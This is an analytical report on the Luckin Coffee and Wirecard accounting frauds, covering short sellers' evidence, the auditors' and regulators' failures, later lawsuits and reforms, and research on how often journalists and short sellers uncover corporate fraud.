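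Luckin's tax rate suggested that it had overstated the share of its revenue from products other than fresh drinks. China charged 6% value-added tax on freshly made drinks and 13% on packaged goods such as nuts and juice. Luckin reported that 23% of its third-quarter revenue came from products other than fresh drinks, so its average tax rate should have been 0.77 × 6% + 0.23 × 13%, or 7.6%. Its filings implied a rate of 6.5%, which fits a share of only 7%. The same calculation had matched Luckin's figures before its stock market listing.

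### How wrong could the count have been?

The number of orders varied widely between Luckin's shops. One in a Shenyang mall filled 37 orders on a Tuesday, while one in a Chengdu office building filled 1,155 on a Thursday. Because of this variation, the average from a sample of shops could miss the true average by chance.

Suppose a single count typically differs from the average by 200 orders, which is more than the shop-by-shop table suggests. If the 981 counts were independent, the standard error (the typical error in the average) would be 200 divided by the square root of 981, or about 6 orders. But 361 shops were counted twice, once on a weekday and once at a weekend, and a busy shop is likely to be busy both times. Treating the sample as 620 observations, one per shop, raises the standard error to 8 orders and the 95% margin to about 16 orders, or 18 items. The 95% range would then be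 245 to 281 items.

The discarded days could have caused a larger error. Staff may have been more likely to remove observers from crowded shops, where they needed the seats. The researchers showed that the failed days came from a similar mix of cities and locations, but those shops could still have been busier. But for all the attempts to average 444 items, the 851 failed days would have needed about 570 orders each, two and a half times as many as the successful days.

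Older shops made up too much of the sample. Shops that had opened by May 2019 provided 77% of the store-days but were 59% of the chain at the end of the year. In the table, the 50 shops with the lowest identification numbers, presumably the oldest, averaged about 335 orders on a weekday, while the 50 with the highest numbers averaged about 196. Some of that difference must come from location, since many of the early shops were in Beijing and Shanghai. Still, having too many older shops in the sample probably made Luckin's sales look higher than they were.

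One of the counting rules, though, could have missed some orders. Luckin's coupons usually covered only one item in an order, so colleagues in an office had a reason to order separately and send one person to collect everything. The observer would have counted that person once. The researchers didn't measure how often this happened.

They also had no counts from July to September, the quarter they accused Luckin of inflating, so they used Quest Mobile's data on Luckin's app. It showed about 530 daily users per shop in the third quarter and 590 during the count. If sales rose and fell with app use, the average shop would have sold less in the third quarter than during the count. This was only a rough guide, because people can open an app without buying anything, but it didn't support the idea that Luckin's shops had been far busier in the summer.

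Every count came from people working for a firm that wanted Luckin's share price to fall, so readers had reason to doubt the counts. The researchers partly addressed this by naming all 620 shops and giving the day of the week and hours for each count, although they did not publish the videos. They also pointed out that every Luckin shop had eight cameras. Luckin or its auditor could have checked footage from those cameras against the company's order records.

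### Publication, denial and Citron's defence

The short seller behind the research feared for the safety of his staff in China. His fear was reasonable, because a Chinese court had sentenced a Canadian researcher, Huang Kun, to two years in prison in 2013 after he investigated a mining company there, apparently for another short seller.

Block told The Wire China that he at first refused to publicise the Luckin research because he would be attaching his name to someone else's work. After other short sellers began calling to ask whether he had read it, he got a copy. His team at Muddy Waters examined its methods, asked to see the underlying data online, and decided within days that it was credible. Muddy Waters therefore contributed a quick check, a well-known name and an audience of roughly 90,000 Twitter followers.

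Luckin replied that the method was flawed and the evidence unsubstantiated. In a statement that Ding quoted, it said its main figures "are tracked in real time and can be verified". According to The China Project, it also said that the report's numbers didn't match "the actual data from the Company's own system". The numbers did differ, but that didn't help settle the question, because the researchers also doubted the system. The SEC later alleged that employees had created a fake operations database. Wirecard's card payment records had the same weakness as evidence.

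Citron also had a financial interest in defending Luckin, because it owned Luckin shares. Its founder, Andrew Left, later told The Wire China that he had called people with hundreds of millions of dollars invested in Luckin, who assured him that business was going well. "Did that turn out to be wrong? Of course," he said. These investors relied mostly on Luckin's own figures and stood to lose money if those figures were false.

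The app download figures Citron cited were also a poor test because Luckin really was growing fast. Its true revenue in the fourth quarter of 2019 was more than double that of a year earlier, so downloads would have risen with or without the fraud. Outsiders had to measure how much Luckin sold to tell whether it was growing as fast as it claimed.

### How Luckin invented the sales

The SEC's *Litigation Release No. 24987* (2020) describes three schemes that used related parties (people or firms connected to Luckin) to fabricate sales between April 2019 and January 2020. Vouchers were central to the fraud. A Wall Street Journal investigation, recounted in QSR Magazine, found that Luckin had sold vouchers for tens of millions of cups of coffee and that some of the buyers were companies with ties to Charles Lu, then its chairman.

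China's market regulator gave a similar account, according to Yicai Global's *Luckin Coffee Booked Millions of Fake Orders Among Other Wrongdoing, Watchdog Says*. It described fake orders in the names of individuals and companies, forged bank statements and false records of consumption. The consumption records mattered because a company normally counts a voucher as revenue only when a customer uses it. These records showed purchases by customers who never appeared at a counter.

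Luckin also had to invent costs. A chain that claims to sell far more coffee should be buying more beans and cups, and a company can use false bills to send money out and bring it back in as sales. The board's investigators found 1.34 billion yuan of invented costs and 2.12 billion yuan of invented revenue.

Unlike Wirecard's missing money, much of the cash from Luckin's false sales existed. The investigators found that outside parties linked to employees or the company had channelled money to Luckin to pay for the false purchases. By the end of 2019, the false transactions had brought in about 1.3 billion yuan more than Luckin had paid out on them, according to its corrected accounts (Luckin Coffee, 2021). A bank confirmation would have exposed Wirecard, but at Luckin it could have shown that the balance was real without revealing that the company had misstated where the money came from.

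### How the estimates compare with the corrected accounts

Luckin's corrected accounts give the average number of items sold per month. Dividing that number by 30 and by the average number of shops gives the items sold per shop per day. For earlier quarters, the results match the figures that the anonymous report charted, so the same calculation gives a fair comparison for 2019.

| Measure | Luckin's original figure | Anonymous report | Corrected accounts |
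|---|---|---|---|
| Items per shop per day, third quarter | 444 | 263 | 263 |
| Items per shop per day, fourth quarter | 483–506 (from forecast) | 263 | 271 |
| Price per item | 11.2 yuan (third quarter) | 9.97 yuan (fourth quarter) | 9.8 yuan (fourth quarter, without delivery fees) |
| Product revenue, third quarter | 1,542m yuan | 784m yuan | 843m yuan |
| Advertising, third quarter | 382m yuan | 148m yuan | at least about 213m yuan |
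| Items other than fresh drinks, third quarter | 22% | 6% | 13% |
| First false sales | none admitted | third quarter of 2019 | April 2019 |

The count was close to Luckin's corrected figures. It matched the third quarter exactly, but partly by luck, because the estimate had a margin of error and the corrected figures include a few coffee machines that nobody watched. For the fourth quarter, when the observers were in the shops, the estimate was 3% too low. The price estimate was within 2%. The corrected quarterly figures are unaudited and come from Luckin itself, but they agree with what the board's investigators found after reviewing more than 550,000 documents and interviewing over 60 people.

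Combining the estimates of volume and price made the revenue estimate a little less accurate. The researchers multiplied 263 items per shop per day by 9.97 yuan per item, then by the number of shops and days, which gave 784 million yuan for the third quarter. This was 7% below the revenue in Luckin's corrected accounts, partly because it left out delivery fees. The estimate implied that Luckin had inflated its revenue by 97%, while the corrected accounts imply 83%.

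The less direct checks were much less accurate. Luckin removed 169 million yuan of false marketing costs from the third quarter. Even if all of that was advertising, the company still spent about 213 million yuan on advertising, well above the researchers' estimate of 148 million. They suspected that Luckin hid most of the missing money in its advertising budget, but more than half of the false costs it removed were for materials. They were right that Luckin exaggerated its sales of snacks and other goods, but wrong about how much. These goods actually made up 13% of items sold in the third quarter and 10% in the fourth.

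The researchers also dated the start of the fraud a quarter too late. They accepted Luckin's reported figure of 345 items per shop per day for the second quarter, although the corrected accounts give 262. Their own tax check had found a mismatch in that quarter, but they seem to have read it as a sign of false snack sales and not asked whether coffee sales were false too. Publication also came too late for many investors. According to QSR Magazine, the SEC alleged in its complaint that Luckin raised more than $864 million during the scheme, a total that evidently leaves out the May 2019 listing. Luckin had received most or all of that money before Muddy Waters tweeted.

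The SEC's percentages look lower than those in the anonymous report mostly because they measure something different. The complaint alleged that Luckin overstated revenue by about 28% in the second quarter and 45% in the third, as shares of the revenue it reported. In the third quarter, Luckin reported 1,542 million yuan, of which 698 million was false. That is 45% of the reported figure, but 83% of the true figure of 843 million. The researchers' 69% also used the true figure as its base, but it covered only the number of items, not their price.

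Luckin first estimated its invented sales at about 2.2 billion yuan and warned that nobody had independently verified the amount, according to its statement as published in Comunicaffe. The final figure was 2.12 billion. More than half of that, 1.17 billion, fell in the fourth quarter, when false sales exceeded the real revenue of 1.05 billion. False and real sales together came to 2.2 billion that quarter, the top of Luckin's forecast. This fits well with the SEC's allegation that the company falsified its results partly to meet its earnings estimates.

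### Penalties, delisting and recovery

The board dismissed the chief executive, Jenny Zhiya Qian, and the chief operating officer, Jian Liu, after finding evidence that both had taken part. It also decided to dismiss 12 other employees and discipline 15 more. Lu lost his position as chairman in July 2020. Luckin could reduce its $180 million SEC penalty by the amount of certain payments to investors during its provisional liquidation in the Cayman Islands, according to Shine's *Luckin Coffee to pay US$180m penalty to settle accounting fraud charges*. Chinese regulators fined Luckin and more than 40 other firms a total of 61 million yuan, about $9 million.

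Caixin Global's *Luckin Discloses It Overstated 2019 Revenue by 328 Million* (2021) dates Luckin's delisting from Nasdaq to June 2020, while the SEC gives 13 July as the end of trading there. The shares moved to the over-the-counter market, where dealers trade shares outside the main exchanges.

The business did far better than the anonymous report had predicted. In the report's second half, the researchers argued that Luckin could never make a profit, because its customers came for the discounts and would buy less if prices rose. They calculated that shops needed at least 13 yuan an item to break even. In the first half of 2021, the average cup cost 14.5 yuan and Luckin's own shops made an operating profit of 417 million yuan, according to Yicai Global's *China Luckin Coffee Shrinks First Half Loss*. Luckin Coffee (2021) reported that revenue in the third quarter of that year, when the company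 was still in provisional liquidation, was more than double that of a year earlier, and that both prices and the number of items sold had risen.

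## Why did auditors and regulators fail to stop the two frauds?

EY approved Wirecard's accounts for every year from 2014 to 2018, and for the last three years it apparently had no direct answer from the bank that supposedly held much of the money. BaFin treated the company's critics as a possible threat to the market, while a private panel with few powers examined the accounts. The auditor did better at Luckin, where EY's Chinese affiliate flagged the false sales during the first annual audit that covered them, but by then Luckin had sold its shares and bonds to investors.

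### What a bank confirmation should prove

International Standard on Auditing 505 sets out how an auditor should obtain a bank confirmation. She decides what to ask, chooses who should answer, sends the request herself and receives the reply directly from the bank. The company only gives the bank permission to answer. The auditor should also check the bank's address independently, because an address from the company may lead to an accomplice. If nobody replies, or the reply looks doubtful, she has to find other evidence or qualify her opinion.

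Wirecard's trustee accounts made its cash harder to verify. The accounts were in the trustee's name, so the bank needed the trustee's permission to answer the auditor. The auditor also had to establish that the money was in the bank and that it belonged to Wirecard. A trustee's letter can help show who owns the money, but it is poor evidence that the money exists, because the trustee may be lying.

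Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that the money is missing. A dishonest trustee would confirm the balance just as readily as an honest one, so the trustee's letter should not change her estimate. Now suppose a fraudster could fake a reply from the bank's head office only one time in ten. If she receives a reply confirming the balance, the chance that the money is missing falls to (0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 1), or about 2%. These numbers are invented, but they show why one letter from the bank would be better evidence than ten more from the trustee.

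The FT reported in June 2020 that EY, in its audits for 2016 to 2018, had not obtained account information directly from OCBC, a large Singapore bank where Wirecard claimed to have up to €1 billion. EY had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and from Wirecard itself. In July 2020 Singapore prosecutors charged a director of the trustee company with falsifying letters about the balances it held.

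Even a letter from a bank is useful only if the auditor knows who sent it. The letters EY received in March 2020 in the names of the two Philippine banks were false.

### EY's doubts and its punishment

EY had doubts about Wirecard three years before the collapse. On 16 and 29 March 2017, it wrote to the company that there was too little proof of some revenue from 2015 and 2016, and it threatened to qualify its audit opinion, as heise online reported in *Wirecard scandal*. It gave a clean opinion on 5 April. A separate forensic investigation of Wirecard's Indian acquisitions, called Project Ring, started in 2016 and stopped in 2018.

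The Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, has ordered EY to give Wirecard's insolvency administrator its documents on the company and answer certain questions about the audits. The documents may show why EY changed its mind during that week in 2017. EY may have had a good reason, since auditors often get missing evidence by threatening to qualify an opinion. But the partner business behind much of Wirecard's revenue was probably invented, so any evidence about it that satisfied EY was probably false.

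In April 2023, the German audit regulator APAS announced that it had found EY in breach of its professional duties in the Wirecard audits for 2016, 2017 and 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of "public interest" companies, such as listed companies and banks. Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures* notes that EY could still renew existing contracts. APAS also fined five current and former EY auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. It said the law doesn't provide a separate penalty for each breach, according to Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits*.

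The fine was tiny compared with the €1.9 billion that EY had failed to check properly. Losing business probably hurt the firm more. Commerzbank, the state development bank KfW and the fund manager DWS had decided to use other auditors.

*German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (The Irish Times, 2023) reports that APAS made no formal decision on whether EY had acted intentionally or negligently. APAS had apparently considered some of the conduct serious enough to refer to prosecutors. A parliamentary question reprinted in the German government's *Ermittlungen der APAS zu den Jahres- und Konzernabschlüssen der Wirecard AG* cites a November 2020 magazine report that APAS had sent Berlin's chief prosecutors information containing serious accusations against EY staff.

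EY's defence is that many people worked together to deceive it. In 2020 it argued that even a very thorough audit might miss such a fraud. In 2023 it expressed regret that the "collusive fraud" had not come to light, according to The Millennial Source's *Germany's APAS drops the hammer on Wirecard's auditor, EY* (2023). The defence has some merit, because the false letters of March 2020 show that Wirecard's helpers could imitate a bank. But collusion doesn't explain why EY had accepted weaker evidence in earlier years. EY would have had a much better chance of discovering the fraud if it had asked OCBC directly.

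### The investors' lawsuits in 2026

EY is the main target of the lawsuits because it can pay. Fiedler reported in *BGH* (2025) that about 50,000 shareholders had claimed €8.5 billion from Wirecard's insolvency estate, which held only €650 million. Even with no other creditors, they would have received less than 8 cents per euro claimed. In November 2025 the BGH ruled that shareholders will get something only if money is left after ordinary creditors, such as lenders, have been paid, as Reiter and Kleinmann explain in *No money for Wirecard shareholders from insolvency estate* (2026).

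Investors first tried to sue EY together through a model case, a German procedure in which one court decides the questions that many suits over false capital-market information have in common. The Munich regional court started the process in March 2022, according to the law firm Heuking (2025). By one count, nearly 8,700 investors had sued and another 19,000 had registered claims (stol.it's *Wirecard-Skandal*).

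In February 2025 the Bavarian court hearing the model case ruled that claims against EY didn't belong in it, reasoning that Wirecard's managers had published the false accounts and EY's opinions on them. The model claimant and 1,076 others appealed, and dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) rejected all the appeals in October 2026. A newer version of the law, in force since July 2024, covers auditors, but MarketScreener reports that it doesn't apply retroactively to Wirecard.

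Investors can still sue EY individually. Their lawyers welcomed the decision because courts can now resume the suits they had suspended during the model case, though Radomsky, in the Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Wirecard-Skandal*, saw it as a setback for shareholders. Glade Michel Wirtz's *Zum Anwendungsbereich des KapMuG* (2026) describes one suspended suit, brought by a bank that had lent Wirecard money. People who had only registered a claim have three months to file a suit, according to Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026). The firm, which represents investors, hopes to finish all the cases in 2027, which seems optimistic after six years of procedural disputes.

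The harder problem for investors is proving intent. The BGH pointed out that EY is liable to them only if it intentionally caused harm in a way that offends good morals. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough, although German courts can infer intent from extreme recklessness. Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach calls the evidence overwhelming, but APAS left the question of intent open, so investors can't rely on its decision alone. The documents that EY must now hand over could be important evidence.

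Some investors have also sued BaFin, so far without success. A Frankfurt court rejected four suits in January 2022, ruling that BaFin isn't liable to individual investors even if it made mistakes (Insurance Journal (2022)).

### BaFin's ban and its complaint against journalists

BaFin was responsible for stopping market manipulation and for the second stage of checks on company accounts. It also supervised banks, but it classified Wirecard as a technology company and supervised only the group's bank.

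The FT published its first article on the Singapore files on 30 January 2019. Wirecard's shares fell by almost 25% during the day and closed about 13% lower. Two days later, BaFin opened an inquiry into possible manipulation. On 18 February it banned investors from opening or enlarging net short positions in Wirecard for two months. These details come from LG Traunstein (2024), a Bavarian regional court's judgment in a suit against BaFin.

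EU law allows such a ban if events seriously threaten financial stability or market confidence. BaFin cited the threat to market confidence. It argued that the press reports had coincided with larger short positions and sharp price movements, which left investors unsure what the shares were worth, and that this uncertainty might spread to other German shares. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, issued a favourable opinion on the ban before it took effect.

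A true report of accounting fraud would also make the price fall and attract short sellers, so none of this showed that the FT was wrong. BaFin therefore had evidence that fitted manipulation and fraud about equally well, and it acted on manipulation first.

On 10 April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against several people, including the journalists who wrote the FT's series, over suspected market manipulation. Munich prosecutors dropped their investigation of the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard had collapsed.

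The shareholder who sued in Traunstein for about €42,000 in damages said the ban and the complaint had persuaded him that the FT's allegations weren't credible, so he kept his shares and bought more. BaFin replied that it had acted lawfully to protect market confidence, and that Wirecard's lenders would have kept lending even without the ban, since they had done so despite the bad press.

The court sided with BaFin. Analysts at three banks had considered a short sellers' attack quite possible, and the court held that a realistic possibility of manipulation was enough to make the ban defensible at the time. It also found no proof that the ban had changed what this shareholder did. The court only had to decide whether BaFin could reasonably have acted as it did with the information it had, not whether the ban was wise.

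The ban may still have misled many other people. Nobody at BaFin had examined whether the partner business existed, but investors could easily take the ban as a sign that the regulator had looked into the allegations and didn't believe them.

### The private panel and ESMA's review

The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body, carried out the first stage of checks on listed companies' accounts. BaFin could ask FREP to examine a company, but it could take over an examination only in certain cases, such as when it had substantial doubts about FREP's work.

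FREP examined Wirecard's 2014 accounts in 2015 and 2016 and found no error. It didn't select the accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017 for examination, and BaFin didn't ask it to. In February 2019, the month of the short-selling ban, BaFin asked FREP to examine Wirecard's accounts for the first half of 2018. BaFin had acted against short sellers in less than three weeks, but FREP had still not found any error when Wirecard collapsed 16 months after that request.

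ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) examined how both bodies had handled Wirecard's accounts. The reviewers tried to judge each decision by what was known at the time, and gave these grades:

| Task | FREP, 2015–2018 | FREP, 2019–2020 | BaFin, 2015–2018 | BaFin, 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting accounts to examine | Partially met expectations | Fully met | Largely met | Fully met |
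| Carrying out examinations | Partially met expectations | Largely met | Not applicable | Largely met |

"Partially" is worse than it sounds. ESMA uses it for severe deficiencies that leave some material risks unaddressed.

ESMA found that both bodies had enough qualified staff, so a shortage of people doesn't explain the failure. FREP missed warnings in the international press between 2016 and 2018. In its examination of the 2014 accounts, it should have looked harder at the money customers owed Wirecard and at how long the customer relationships would keep their value. It should also have been more sceptical of Wirecard when whistleblowers and journalists made allegations during the examination.

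In 2019 BaFin and FREP were slow to examine Wirecard's partner revenue, the most important part of its business. The press had raised serious doubts about this revenue early in the year, but the examination didn't cover it until October. ESMA also thought FREP had sometimes been too slow to contact relevant people or act on what it learned.

The division of work made a fraud investigation difficult. Both bodies said they had no power to conduct or order a forensic investigation. They had to notify prosecutors if they suspected a crime, but they believed they needed strong evidence to do so, and ESMA doubted that they had the powers to collect it. BaFin notified prosecutors on 18 June 2020, after EY told it about the false balance confirmations.

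Similarly, BaFin could take over from FREP only if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work, but it neither requested nor received enough detailed information to judge that work properly. Secrecy rules also limited what BaFin and FREP could tell each other. If APAS concluded that an auditor had broken the rules, it couldn't tell either of them.

Communication was poor inside BaFin too. Its accounting team missed relevant press articles, sometimes even when the share price had dropped sharply after publication. Another team knew of a complaint that should have raised concerns about Wirecard's accounts, but didn't pass it on because it thought the complaint mattered only to other teams.

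Some employees on BaFin's market-abuse team had traded Wirecard securities, and BaFin lacked full information about what its staff owned. ESMA did not find that anyone on the accounting team had traded the shares. It also criticised how often BaFin reported on the case to the finance ministry and in how much detail, but found no concrete evidence that the ministry had influenced BaFin's decisions.

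The investor group Better Finance (2020) complained that ESMA hadn't examined how BaFin handled the FT's warnings. The complaint is only partly fair, because ESMA did criticise the accounting reviewers for missing press reports. But ESMA left short selling and market abuse out of its review, and so avoided judging a ban it had supported.

### The Bundestag inquiry

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, set up a committee of inquiry in October 2020. The committee questioned more than 100 witnesses, including then chancellor Angela Merkel and then finance minister Olaf Scholz, and published its report in June 2021. It could ask about EY, BaFin, prosecutors and ministers together, while ESMA's review covered only part of the official response.

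The committee appointed Martin Wambach, a partner at another accounting firm, to examine EY's work. He concluded that EY had missed or failed to pursue signs of fraud, and had relied on managers' word on important questions. His conclusions fit what is known about the trustee accounts and the 2017 opinion.

The inquiry also heard that some of the suspicion of journalists had come from Wirecard itself. Its lawyer had told Munich prosecutors that journalists were demanding millions of euros from the company in return for not publishing critical stories. The prosecutors passed this unsupported claim to BaFin shortly before the short-selling ban, and BaFin relied partly on it.

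The head of APAS admitted to the committee that he had bought Wirecard shares while his office was investigating EY, and he lost his job. BaFin's president, Felix Hufeld, also had to leave in 2021. He had acknowledged in June 2020 that BaFin was among the organisations that had failed to prevent the scandal.

Members agreed that EY had performed badly. The governing parties mostly blamed Wirecard's managers and EY, but opposition parties also blamed the finance ministry, which oversaw BaFin, and held Scholz politically responsible.

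### What Luckin's auditor had checked

Luckin's auditor was Ernst & Young Hua Ming, EY's affiliate in mainland China. It audited the 2017 and 2018 accounts that Luckin used for its May 2019 listing. The first false sales came in April 2019, after the period the audit covered.

Luckin's false sales first appeared in quarterly figures, which get less scrutiny than annual accounts. Fudan University School of Management's *Is Ernst & Young to be blamed for the Luckin fraud?* quotes accounting professor Li Ruoshan, who pointed out that EY had only reviewed Luckin's quarterly statements. In a review, the accountant mainly questions managers and looks for figures that don't make sense, but doesn't test the company's internal controls or investigate possible fraud. The false results for the second and third quarters of 2019 could therefore reach investors before anyone had audited them.

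EY began to find the problem while auditing Luckin's full-year 2019 accounts. It never issued an audit report on the original figures and argued that it was therefore not liable for the fraud, according to Yicai Global's *Auditor EY Denies Liability for Luckin Coffee Financial Scandal*. EY said that China's finance ministry sent teams in May 2020 to examine Luckin's records and EY's draft audit papers. By EY's own account, the teams' findings supported its position.

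### Did the short sellers' report prompt EY to look?

EY said in a July 2020 statement that it had noticed an anomaly in Luckin's 2019 accounts in late January and brought in its anti-fraud team. If EY's dates are right, it probably became suspicious before Muddy Waters tweeted the anonymous report on 31 January.

A different account had appeared in April in Yicai Global's *Auditor Anti-Fraud Team Led to Luckin Confession, Sources Say*. A person close to the management of EY China told the news site that the report had "immediately alerted EY", which then sent more than ten anti-fraud specialists to Luckin. The article notes that EY hadn't confirmed this. The source was anonymous, but it's hard to see why someone close to EY would invent a story that gave short sellers part of the credit.

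The two accounts could both be true. Short sellers were passing the report around before Muddy Waters published it, so someone at EY might have known about it in January. Or EY could have found something odd by itself and sent a large team only after the public accusation. EY also had a reason to say it noticed first, because this made its ordinary audit work look better.

The timing makes it a little less likely that routine work alone led to the discovery. China's New Year holiday began on 24 January 2020, and the government extended it to 2 February because of the coronavirus. Late January was therefore an unusual time to make progress on an annual audit, though auditors may have worked through the holiday.

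Luckin said in a statement that the audit had brought the issues to the board's attention. The board formed its investigating committee on 19 March, according to Yang (2020), in *Luckin's net revenue inflated by over 2b yuan in 2019*. That was 48 days after the tweet and two weeks before the company's public admission. The report probably made EY investigate faster or more thoroughly, but the evidence doesn't establish that EY would have missed the fraud without it.

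### Why US inspectors couldn't see the audit papers

A company listed in the US must use an auditor registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The PCAOB inspects these firms by picking some of their completed audits and reading the working papers, which record what the auditors tested and what evidence they accepted. In 2019 it could not carry out these inspections in mainland China.

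China treated audit papers as potentially sensitive information and required firms to keep papers produced in China inside the country. Foreign regulators needed permission to inspect them there. A revised securities law that took effect in March 2020 also banned people and organisations from sending documents about securities business to foreign authorities without approval. A 2013 agreement allowed the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, to request papers for enforcement cases but did not provide for regular inspections. EY Hua Ming could therefore audit a Nasdaq company without the PCAOB being able to check its work.

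After Luckin's collapse, the US Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law in December 2020. The act required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB couldn't inspect its auditor for three years in a row. Congress later reduced this to two years. Hundreds of Chinese companies, including Alibaba, faced a possible ban.

In August 2022 US and Chinese regulators signed an agreement to let PCAOB inspectors examine audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. The inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn reading papers and questioning auditors from KPMG's mainland affiliate and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. It can reverse that finding if China obstructs inspections again.

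In its first inspections, the PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four audits it examined at KPMG's affiliate and in three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. A serious deficiency means that the auditor hadn't collected enough evidence for its opinion, but the accounts could still be accurate. The PCAOB had also chosen these audits because it considered them risky.

Better access for inspectors probably wouldn't have stopped the Luckin fraud. Inspectors usually look at finished audits, and EY hadn't finished its 2019 audit when it found the false sales. Earlier inspections could have made Chinese auditors more careful, but nobody knows whether this would have changed EY's quarterly reviews.

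### The main causes, and what Germany changed in 2021

Lack of access mattered least of the four main causes of failure. US inspectors could not see Chinese audit papers, and BaFin and FREP lacked the powers they needed to investigate fraud. But EY could ask for bank confirmations at Wirecard and refuse to sign off on the accounts if nobody supplied them.

Reliance on documents from the company and its partners did more damage at Wirecard, because EY's approval gave everyone else a reason to trust the accounts. Banks could cite EY's clean opinion when they lent money, and shareholders could cite the banks' lending. All of these judgments depended partly on the same false documents, even though they looked independent.

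Germany responded with the Act to Strengthen Financial Market Integrity, most of which took effect on 1 July 2021. The biggest change gave BaFin sole responsibility for examining listed companies' accounts, which it had shared with FREP, a private panel, until the end of 2021. In a similar case, BaFin would no longer have to wait for the panel to finish. It can now also demand information from auditors and other people, question them, and search premises with a judge's approval.

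The act also banned BaFin employees from trading in many securities, required listed companies to change auditors after ten years, and ended the option of an extension. It raised the limit on an auditor's liability to a listed company from €4 million to €16 million for ordinary negligence, and removed the limit for gross negligence. But these liability rules cover claims by the company that hired the auditor. Shareholders who sue an auditor directly still generally have to prove intentional harm, much like those suing EY.

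The reform did less to stop BaFin from treating critics as the threat. BaFin is now better able to check an allegation of false accounting before deciding whether the people making it are manipulating the market. But the EU rule it used for the Wirecard ban is still in force and doesn't require BaFin to check the company's accounts first.

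## How often do short sellers and journalists uncover fraud, and how often are they wrong?

Journalists exposed about 13% of the large US corporate frauds that came to light between 1996 and 2004, and short sellers perhaps a similar share. But most corporate fraud seems to go undetected, so each group probably catches about one fraud in 25. No reliable figure exists for how often their accusations are false, because it is hard to prove that an accused company was honest.

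### Who exposes fraud in large US companies

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They started with 2,171 class actions, in which shareholders sue a company together. Removing small and foreign companies, dismissed suits, settlements below $3 million and a few other groups left 216 cases of alleged fraud. For each case, they read about 800 news articles to find out who started the events that brought it to light.

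| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Stock analysts | 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Law firms | 3% |

Short sellers are harder to count. They gain from spreading bad news but have no reason to reveal themselves as its source, so the researchers looked for unusually large short positions before each fraud came out. Their most generous count puts financial market participants, who may include short sellers, at 38%. Shareholders, analysts and auditors make up 27 points of that, leaving about 11 for short sellers.

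Journalists matter more in big cases. Weighting each case by its fines and settlements raised the share of cases exposed by journalists to 24%. Finding a small accounting problem at an unknown company doesn't make a reporter famous, and reporters who broke fraud stories were more likely to find a better job than colleagues at the same publication. Auditors had the opposite incentive, because they were more likely to lose the client if they exposed a fraud.

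Employees often learn about a fraud by doing their jobs, while a short seller has to search for it. Money also makes employees more willing to speak. Under US law, people who reveal fraud against the government get 15–30% of what it recovers. This applies especially often in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of healthcare frauds but only 14% of those in other industries. They took a large risk by speaking, since in 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person claimed to have been fired, forced out or given significantly different duties as a result.

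These figures are old, and some changed during the period. Auditors exposed 6% of frauds before the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, large US companies that collapsed in 2001 and 2002, and 24% afterwards. A stricter auditing standard on fraud took effect at about the same time, so the share of frauds that auditors expose today may be well above the 10% in the table.

Crediting one person is also difficult. The researchers credited journalists only if the story cited no source, not even an anonymous one, but they admit that an employee may still have secretly tipped off the reporter. Wirecard would be hard to classify, since a hedge fund manager, a company lawyer and the FT all helped to expose it.

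Nearly all 216 cases were settled without a verdict, so some may have involved negligence or honest mistakes rather than fraud. The sample also can't show how often accusers were wrong, because the researchers removed weak accusations.

### How often the press gets there before the regulator

Gregory Miller, an accounting researcher, found a larger role for journalists in *The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (2006). He examined 263 companies that the SEC had pursued over false accounts. In 29% of these cases, the press had written about the problem before the company or the SEC made it public.

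This is more than twice the 13% that Dyck and his co-authors found, mainly because Miller included articles that repeated an allegation from an analyst, an auditor or a lawsuit, while Dyck's team looked for whoever made the allegation first. Miller found that articles based on a reporter's own analysis gave investors new information, but articles that repeated other people's allegations generally didn't.

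He also found that reporters favoured companies that interested many readers and frauds that were cheap to investigate. Wirecard was expensive to investigate but had become one of Germany's most valuable companies. A newspaper would have had much less reason to spend years investigating a small industrial parts supplier whose accounts were just as false.

### Short positions before a fraud comes out

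Many short sellers act on a suspicion without publishing anything. *Short Sellers and Financial Misconduct* (Karpoff and Lou, 2010) examined short interest, the number of shares that investors have sold short and not yet bought back, in companies that had misrepresented their accounts. The excess over the expected level rose steadily during the 19 months before the public learned of the misrepresentation, particularly when the misconduct was severe.

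Some short sellers had therefore noticed something more than a year early. Karpoff and Lou studied only companies that had misrepresented their accounts, so their findings don't show that a heavily shorted company is probably a fraud. Investors also short honest companies because they think the shares are too expensive, and the sample leaves those companies out.

Misconduct also came to light sooner when short selling was heavier. Short sellers may have sped up the discovery, for example by tipping off reporters. Or some frauds may have been easier to spot, so they attracted short sellers and would have come out quickly anyway.

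A randomised experiment helps to separate these explanations. In 2005 the SEC started a trial that lifted some restrictions on short selling for a random group of companies. Vivian Fang, Allen Huang and Jonathan Karpoff used it to test whether the threat of short selling changes how companies report their earnings. They found that companies in the trial manipulated their earnings less while it lasted and went back to their old behaviour when it ended, according to a summary by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2017). Frauds that these companies had started before the trial were also more likely to come out. Because the SEC chose the companies at random, differences in how easy the frauds were to spot are unlikely to explain these results.

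### How much fraud nobody finds

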